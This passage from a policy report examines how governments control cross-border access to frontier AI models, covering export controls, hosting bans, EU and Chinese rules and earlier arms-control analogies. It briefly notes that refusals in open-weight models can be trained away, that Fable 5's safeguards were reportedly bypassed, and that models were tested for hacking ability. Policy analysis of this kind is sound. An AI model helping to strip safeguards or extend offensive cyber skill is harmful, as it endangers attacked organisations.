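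The developer keeps some legal control through the licence. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, while Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive one, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A developer can sue a company that breaks the licence, but only if it knows who is using the model.

A ban on a model with public weights is hardest to enforce against private copies. The compressed weights of even the largest models fit on a few disks, and the owner can run them without an internet connection. A government can make possession illegal, but it would have to search people's computers to enforce that law.

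Companies that host the model for paying customers are much easier to find than private copies, since they advertise. Developers may also depend on these hosts. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. A government can order hosts on its own territory to stop, but that order would not cover hosts abroad or remove private copies.

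### The cost of running a model

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes uncompressed, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with a typical small model of 8 billion parameters. The comparison uses a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H200 chip and a home internet speed of 100 megabits per second.

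| | Kimi K3.1 Pro, uncompressed | Kimi K3.1 Pro, four bits | Small model, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Hardware to hold them | 40 H200 chips | 10 H200 chips | A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory |
| Cost of the chips | $1.2 million | $300,000 | Nothing beyond the laptop |
| Download time | 5 days | 31 hours | 5 minutes |

These are minimum figures, since they leave out working memory, servers, electricity and staff. The small model uses perhaps a cent's worth of electricity an hour.

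Paying a host to run the model costs far less than buying the chips. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. At those prices, a question with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer costs 0.9 cents, so the $300,000 for ten chips would pay for 33 million of them. Hardly any individual or small firm would buy the chips just to save money.

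Someone could also run the model very slowly on a home computer. Only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are used to produce each token, but they change from one token to the next, so the computer has to store all of them. If it kept the compressed weights on a disk that reads 5 gigabytes a second, each token would take about ten seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour and a half. That might be acceptable for a single question, but an agent that needs a million tokens to finish a job would take about four months.

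For now, a rule on hosting would affect most users of the largest models. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year, so the protection would not last. Even if a government kept today's best open-weight models off its hosting companies' servers, similar abilities might be available on home computers by the end of 2027.

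A hosting ban is also least effective against the groups a government may fear most. A foreign intelligence service can afford ten chips, or several thousand, and a criminal group could rent them for a few days.

### Apps, hosting and downloads

Rules on apps are the easiest to enforce, because Apple and Google run the app stores on most phones. Germany's regulator contacted both companies about DeepSeek in 2025. Removing an app keeps casual users from sending their data to its developer. Removal doesn't affect the weights, but that hardly matters if the government is only worried about where the data goes.

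A rule on hosting covers more companies and takes more work to enforce. Cloud providers rent out chips as well as finished AI services, and a provider that rents a customer sixteen chips may not know which model the customer loads onto them. The rule could also leave hosts abroad uncovered. If the US government barred American companies from hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro but left Moonshot's own service open, some users would switch to Moonshot and send it questions that had stayed on American servers. A badly designed hosting ban could therefore make privacy worse.

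American users have also come to rely more on these models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, the largest model router, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most businesses do, and many are outside the United States, so the share of all American use must be much lower. But a hosting ban would disrupt far more work now than two years ago.

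The furthest-reaching proposal would have banned importing the models themselves. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success drove down American technology stocks. Section 3 would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Wilful violators would have faced the criminal penalties for breaking export controls.

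TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The $100 million fine belongs to a different part of the bill, which forbids AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. The bill doesn't define "importation" or mention downloads, so a court would probably have had to decide whether a download counts, though it is hard to see what else importing a free model could mean.

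The bill's extremely broad definitions cover any technology or intellectual property, including copyrighted works, that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Read literally, the bill could make it illegal for an American to bring home a research paper from a university in Beijing.

Yet the import ban would still have allowed a lot of use of Chinese models. It did not forbid Americans to run models already in the country or copy them for each other, and everyone would have had 180 days to download them before it took effect. The ban also poorly matched one of its stated reasons. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Senator Hawley's office described DeepSeek as "data-harvesting", a concern that applies only to the hosted service.

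Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle innovation and damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. The bill would probably have done more to stop American universities from studying Chinese models than to stop criminals from using them.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records no amendments or further action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

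### Stopping a release before it happens

The Chinese government has more power over these models than the American government does, because most of the companies that publish the strongest open weights are in China. In July, Potkin (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law.

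Nobody had published a rule at that point. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised businesses to stop assuming that every new Chinese model would come with downloadable weights, and to keep a backup provider.

Potkin found a hint of how limits might work in a summary of a May meeting of Chinese legal experts. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be limited to domestic use. A domestic-only model could hardly have public weights, though, because anyone in China could send the files abroad. The developer would have to host the model or give the weights only to organisations it trusted, which may be why officials also discussed penalties for leaks.

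The draft export rules of October 2026 were milder than that. They would add 14 technologies to the list of banned exports and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40 technologies, 23 are in AI. The bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the rules would exempt AI technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers.

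China can't take back published weights, and the exemption reflects that. It is less clear how the rules would apply to future releases. The commerce ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Uploading weights to an American website would seem to meet that test. If so, a developer would need permission before publishing a restricted model. If the government instead exempted anything published, a company could escape the rules by publishing first.

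Chinese developers kept publishing model weights in the meantime. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download around the time the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the government was still taking comments, although the model is well above the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters. Beijing may have approved of these releases, or it may not have wanted to enforce unfinished rules.

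Companies can also close their models without an order. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a rival to the best American models, and kept the weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba had taken part in the talks with the government, but that is weak evidence that officials asked it to keep the weights private. The company already had both closed and open-weight models in July, and it can charge for its best model more easily if nobody else can host it. Because the weights are private, users abroad could lose Qwen4-Max as suddenly as they lost Fable 5.

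### Removing an ability before release

A developer can also try to leave the most dangerous abilities out of a model it publishes. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks the model learned from by trial and error. The company said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

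Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
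| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts took away about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had already judged K3 able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

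But the drop from 90.5% to 81% doubles the failure rate. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, with no retries, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. An attacker who could retry each step would lose much less.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash limits the benefit further. An attacker who wants the best open-weight model for this kind of work can use it, so Moonshot's restraint protects people mainly from the extra skill that the uncut version of Moonshot's model would have added.

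Removing the training material should last longer than teaching a model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can train a refusal away and recover a skill the model already has, but they would have to teach it a skill it never learned. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever its base model learned about hacking, because Moonshot built it on the same base model as Kimi K3 and, according to the PyTorchKR post, made the cuts in the later stages of training. Someone with suitable data could build on that knowledge. Training a model of this size takes far more hardware than running it, which would stop most criminals but not a well-funded state.

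The cuts seem to have harmed programmers little. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The cuts probably harmed security staff more. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and a model that is worse at finding flaws will miss some of the flaws in that software.

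## Which access rules cross borders today, and why is there no common one?

Every rule that decides who may use a frontier model across a border is national or European. The United States can stop an American company from serving foreigners, the EU can set conditions for foreign companies that sell there, and China can block foreign services that skip its filing process. None of these rules requires a company to serve anyone, so a company facing conflicting rules from two governments can usually comply with both by withdrawing the model. Governments have discussed AI at the UN, the G7 and several summits without agreeing on who may use which model, partly because a country that restricts its models alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

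### American export law

The US Export Administration Regulations control goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS normally puts an item on a public list, and companies then need a licence to send it to certain countries. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which Rozenshtein explains imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public comment period for a new rule. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was probably another. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

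A government can issue a letter quickly, which helps in an emergency. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally capable model can keep selling. Outsiders may also never see the government's reasons.

The regulations also apply to foreigners inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to one of them is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. This makes no difference when an order covers all foreigners, but it would matter a great deal if the order covered only some countries.

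BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes many refugees. The June order covered "any foreign national", which, read literally, includes permanent residents. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to rely on a narrower reading that excludes them.

Deemed export rules may also apply to customers. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company could unintentionally give foreign staff access to a controlled model. A sales tool might send requests to the model in the background, or a program might switch automatically to a provider's newest model. If a Brazilian contractor in Texas uses either one, the American company that installed it may need a licence.

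### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives an answer, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the government thinks it is controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on them would hardly affect the user in Toronto, who never receives them. It would mainly affect foreign employees with access to the weights.

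An answer that explains how to build certain hacking tools could be controlled technology, just as an email from a human expert could. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* defines "release" to include written exchanges of technology with a foreign person. But most answers are more like a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet, which contain no controlled technology.

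The government can justify banning all use over a few dangerous answers only by arguing that the model's safeguards cannot block them. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. If the bypass produced only what less capable models also produced, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the argument for cutting off every foreigner is much weaker.

The broadest theory, that any use of a model is an export, conflicts with the Commerce Department's long-standing guidance on cloud software. That guidance was still the position of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The June order would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the model's weights and certain kinds of answers, but Anthropic could then have kept serving most foreign customers. The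 government lifted the order after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide the question.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a bill that would let BIS control remote access directly. Representative Michael Lawler's version came to the House floor on 12 January 2026 under a procedure for bills with broad support (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, pointing out that the main export-control statute does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

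After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still before Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared. Like Senator Hawley's import ban, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they cannot legally buy. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill for this reason and recommends a wider definition of cloud infrastructure than the Senate text contains. A law written for chip rental may be a poor fit for access to Fable 5, because people who query the model only get answers, while those who rent chips can train a model on them.

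The House text might still cover models. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS could extend existing export controls to cover remote access to American goods, software or technology if it determined that using the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. For a hosted model, BIS would presumably have to control the model itself first, by listing it or sending another letter. It could then restrict use from abroad without arguing that a model's answer is an export.

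Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. For chips, BIS got around the problem in November 2026 by putting the licence requirement on the chips in a data centre instead of on the customer's remote use of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

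### The rule on weights that never took effect

The United States briefly had a general rule on model weights. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. The control did not cover open-weight models. Its threshold was based on the amount of computation used in training, and BIS could adjust it, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

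Companies from a list of friendly countries could have received the weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely. A controlled model would have stayed controlled even if someone compressed it or trained it further. Weights produced abroad would also have been controlled if the data centre that produced them relied on controlled American chips. A firm in Abu Dhabi that had trained a large enough closed model on such chips might have needed American permission to send it to its own office in Nairobi.

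The rule, like China's draft of October 2026, would have restricted installing a model on a server abroad but would hardly have affected people who only use hosted models.

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). This was almost four months after President Trump retook office, although Rozenshtein writes that he rescinded the rule immediately. BIS promised to publish the formal repeal and a replacement rule later, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS gave no timetable for either. AGORA now lists the rule as defunct.

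The Commerce Department objected in part that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Thirteen months later, the department sent Anthropic an order that made no exception for allies.

### An American framework nobody outside can read

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic surveillance, decides which models are "covered" based on their hacking abilities. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government can help choose those partners.

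The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that. If the government took all 30 days and partners then had the model to themselves for 13, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days. The added delay could be shorter if the developer would have spent some of that time finishing the product anyway.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company, or a hospital abroad that wanted to be a trusted partner, could not use it to challenge a refusal.

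Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. More than ten companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. Advisers told them it would cover only closed models for now, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

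It makes sense to keep a hacking test secret, because a developer could train a model to stay just below a published threshold, but that reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners. A bank in Madrid cannot find out whether it is eligible, or whether being Spanish counts against it. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, also doubts that the process is voluntary in practice. She thinks companies would be unable to refuse once the White House saw a security risk, and the GPT-5.6 launch supports that view.

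In late September, six American companies signed another set of voluntary promises with the White House. The promises focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. These measures could make models safer for users everywhere, but they do not determine which users a company may serve.

### How far European and Chinese rules reach

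The EU's AI Act applies to a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Among other duties, providers of the models with the greatest risks must test them against attacks and report serious incidents, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so, according to RUSI. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to the model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

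RUSI contrasts the EU's framework with the American one. Both let a government examine a company's model, but the EU's powers are set out in a published law, which a company can read in advance and cite in court. The law does not guarantee that the examination will be good. RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

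The Act exempts open-weight models from some of the paperwork unless they are in the highest risk class. If Moonshot broke the rules, the Commission could fine it or tell it to stop offering the model, but the copies already on European computers would remain.

China requires every AI service for the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, and products must show their filing numbers, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover services offered from abroad to people in China, and let the authorities block those that don't comply. The rules don't apply to services offered only to people in other countries, so the filing requirement bans unfiled services in China without limiting what Chinese companies sell abroad.

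### One model under conflicting rules

Suppose a company in California builds a hosted model and wants to sell it in Frankfurt and Shanghai.

| | When the rule applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A foreigner would get controlled technology, or BIS has sent a letter | Get a licence first |
| EU | The company offers the model in the EU | Test it, report incidents and give the AI Office access on request |
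| China | The public in China can use the service | Pass a security assessment and file before launch |

Normally the company can obey all three sets of rules, though it may decide that selling in China isn't worth the effort. Suppose the model has been on sale in Frankfurt for six months when BIS orders the company to cut off every foreign national. In the same week, the AI Office, whose evaluators are European citizens, demands access to evaluate the model because of a serious incident in Germany. If the company gives them access, it risks criminal penalties in the United States, but if it refuses, it risks a European fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

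The company could ask BIS for a licence that covers the evaluators, but BIS could take weeks or refuse. It could send documents instead of giving access to the model, but technical documents may also contain controlled technology. If the company withdrew the model from Europe, it would end most of its future duties there, but the AI Office might still investigate something that happened while the model was on sale, without being able to examine the model.

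No such conflict arose in June 2026, partly because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, a month after the United States lifted its order. A new order of the same kind could create one.

A Chinese company that had installed a restricted model on a server in Frankfurt could face a similar problem. If the AI Office asked for the technical details, the company might need Beijing's permission under the October draft to send them. In both cases the government that controls the technology has the stronger position, because the EU can punish a company for refusing but cannot make the other government issue a licence.

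### What international bodies have decided

Several international bodies work on AI, and some of their decisions concern access in general terms. None of the documents below sets a rule on which country's people may use which model.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel summarises research in reports that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a model's hacking abilities but not recommend who should have access to the model. The dialogue lets governments and others exchange views. Neither body can bind a state. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, although a government that cuts off a foreign country's access to a model will usually cite national security.

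The G7, a group of rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The code covers testing models and managing risks before and after release, but not which countries developers should serve. G7 leaders met at Evian in France in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the order, and the meeting settled nothing about access.

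The AI summits have come closest to a common rule on release. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to cooperate on identifying serious risks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. This could have worked as a shared standard across borders if they had agreed on one limit, but each company sets its own, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores its limit. By contrast, the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 noted a voluntary charter to widen access to basic AI resources.

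The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a binding treaty on AI in 2024. The treaty requires each member state to consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but leaves the decision to that state. It also does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a country could sign it and still block every other signatory's access to its AI models.

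The United States and nine partners, not including China, launched a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes work on how to test models, which is useful preparation for a common rule because governments can hardly restrict dangerous models together if they disagree about which ones are dangerous. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, they left it to their governments to decide what to do about the results.

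The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limits what the two governments do with their own systems and did not require either country to give up any customers.

Members of the World Trade Organization have promised in many areas not to favour one foreign country over another, but the treaties contain exceptions for national security, so they don't provide a general rule on access. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh cites weaker enforcement of these trade rules as part of the background to the June order and expects more such measures.

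### Why two suppliers find it hard to hold back

A simple game shows why these meetings have produced so little. In it, two countries make all the frontier models, and each decides whether to restrict foreign access to the most dangerous ones or supply them to everyone. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | Country B restricts | Country B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Country A restricts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
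| Country A supplies | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If two countries both restrict access to their AI models, they lose some sales, but each faces fewer attacks by people using the other's models. If only one does, the other gets all the customers and the influence that comes with them. The country that restricts access gains almost no safety, because attackers use the other country's models.

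Suppose A expects B to restrict. A gets 3 by restricting and 4 by supplying, so it supplies. If A expects B to supply, A gets 0 by restricting and 1 by supplying, so it still supplies. B reasons in the same way, so both supply and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restricting, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to restrict does not help, because A does better by supplying even if it believes the promise.

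Suppose the lone supplier's score is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because other countries would punish it. If B restricts, A now gets 3 by restricting and only 2 by supplying, so A restricts too. If B supplies, A still prefers to supply. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each country wants to do whatever the other does.

A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B to restrict. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restricting. On average, A gets 3*p* by restricting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 by supplying, so restricting is better when *p* is above one half. Anything that makes A more confident that B will restrict, such as B's record of keeping similar agreements, can therefore change A's choice. In the original game, A would have supplied at any value of *p*.

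Real governments also make this choice more than once. In the original game, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the other country responds by supplying permanently, the country that broke the agreement loses 2 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if each country values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If breaches go unnoticed for two rounds, each must value the next round at least 58% as much, so slow detection makes an agreement much harder to sustain.

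A country could easily miss a breach in which the other side quietly offers a hosted model to a few favoured foreign customers, but that access can end when the agreement is repaired. Everyone would notice a company publishing its model's weights, but nobody can take them back, so the threat to respond in the next round is a poor remedy for any permanent harm they cause.

The game assumes that both countries are better off if both restrict access, and some people reject this. Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models to stay open to the world because they think denying access pushes customers towards Chinese ones. If both countries gained more from supplying everyone than from restricting together, they would supply everyone and there would be no dilemma. Both probably do gain more from supplying most models. The game better describes a few abilities, such as advanced hacking, where each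 country has reason to fear the other's customers.

Americans who oppose restraint often argue that China would never reciprocate. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China has regulated AI for years and that the reciprocity "had already been there". The filing system does show that Beijing is willing to make its own companies wait, but it controls what people in China can use, and a government can restrict that while selling freely abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the Chinese alternatives. Beijing did so to create demand for Chinese chips, so this is not good evidence of restraint either. The October draft is better evidence because it would limit what Chinese companies can deploy overseas. It also suggests that each country may come to restrict its models for its own reasons, without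 any promise from the other.

### Countries that only buy

Most countries do not make frontier models, so they are not players in this game. They would suffer from some of the same attacks, but they would also lose access if the two suppliers agreed to restrict. Suppose each of ten buying countries scores 1 when both suppliers sell freely and 0 when both restrict, counting the harm from attacks. Mutual restriction raises the suppliers' combined score from 2 to 6 and lowers the buyers' from 10 to 0. An agreement can thus be good for the two countries that sign it but bad for the world as a whole. If attacks did enough damage in the buying countries, the agreement would be good for the world too.

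Froman says that after June, buyers must choose between American models that could disappear at any time and domestic or open-weight models, largely Chinese, that are somewhat worse and carry other risks. Froman compares American control over Fable 5 to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison exaggerates buyers' dependence, since a country can replace a model within months but has no substitute for a strait. It does capture the political effect, because a government that has seen one cut-off will plan for another.

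Some buyers of foreign AI models are trying to build their own. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission proposed a law to expand the EU's computing infrastructure. Latin America and Southeast Asia have regional models, Latam-GPT and SEA-LION. Few of these projects are likely to reach the frontier soon, but a government with a usable model of its own can bargain harder with foreign suppliers. Meanwhile, Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, and the chance to gain such customers tempts a lone supplier.

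American companies know that their foreign customers are worried. After the United States announced sweeping tariffs in 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise offers some protection against a legally doubtful order, but Microsoft would probably still have to obey the order during the case.

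Suppliers and buyers therefore want different things from a common rule. The two suppliers in the game need a way to stop each other from selling, while a hospital in Kenya or a bank in Chile mainly needs assurance that nobody will cut it off without warning. Buyers could offer to help keep dangerous users out in return for a notice period, or for the right to keep using a model they depend on while they look for another.

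## What would make worldwide enforcement workable?

Governments could probably enforce a worldwide limit on the largest training runs if the United States and China both wanted one, because such runs need thousands of chips whose supply depends on a handful of companies. Governments could also delay foreign access to hosted models, though usually only until a rival catches up. Once weights are public, the history of export controls suggests that no agreement would help much.

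### Four earlier attempts

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which computers could break by trying all of the roughly one trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days on borrowed workstations. Strong encryption was already abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon left the country. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recover the code.

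Foreign companies began selling strong encryption that American companies could not export, and online shops needed secure payments. The US government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000. The policy probably delayed the routine use of strong encryption by some years, which the intelligence agencies may have counted as a success. But some American companies had also sold the weak version at home to avoid maintaining two products. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

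The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of exporting states that agree on lists of arms and sensitive technology, then control exports of them under their own laws. In December 2013 its 41 members added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. But the tools that a bank's security team uses to test its defences do much the same things as spyware. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a software flaw, and the department withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, but the US did not issue its rule until 2021. China and Israel, both home to companies that sell hacking tools, were not members.

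The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, agreed to sell certain nuclear equipment only if the buyer accepted international inspections. The group now has 48 members. Pakistan still tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. But a bomb programme takes most countries many years and a lot of money, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

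The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, was developing replacements. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them switch. Every country has since joined, and production has almost ended. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

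| | Encryption | Intrusion software | Nuclear equipment | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Anyone who can program | Many companies, some outside the group | Seven states at first | A few large companies |
| Physical bottleneck | None | None | Uranium, reactors, enrichment plants | Chemical plants |
| Detectability | Very low | Low | High at declared sites | High, from air samples |
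| Shared interest | Weak | Mixed | Strong among suppliers | Strong |
| Substitutes | Equally strong foreign products | Products from outside the group | Few | Safer chemicals |
| Result | Mostly dropped | Narrowed | Long delays, some failures | Nearly complete |

CFCs met all five conditions and encryption met none, so the four cases can't show which condition matters most. They do show that a substitute can make a ban easier to enforce or defeat it. Refrigerator makers wanted cooling and didn't need CFCs in particular, so a safer chemical made it easy for them to comply. But a foreign encryption program gave buyers what the American rule was meant to withhold.

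Frontier AI models have both harmless and dangerous substitutes. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes loses nothing by using a model that is bad at hacking. An attacker who can't use Mythos 5 will look for an open-weight model that can hack.

### How AI compares

| | Hosted models | Published weights | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Anyone with a copy | Very few chip and machine makers |
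| Physical bottleneck | The provider's servers | Only the hardware to run the largest models | Chip factories |
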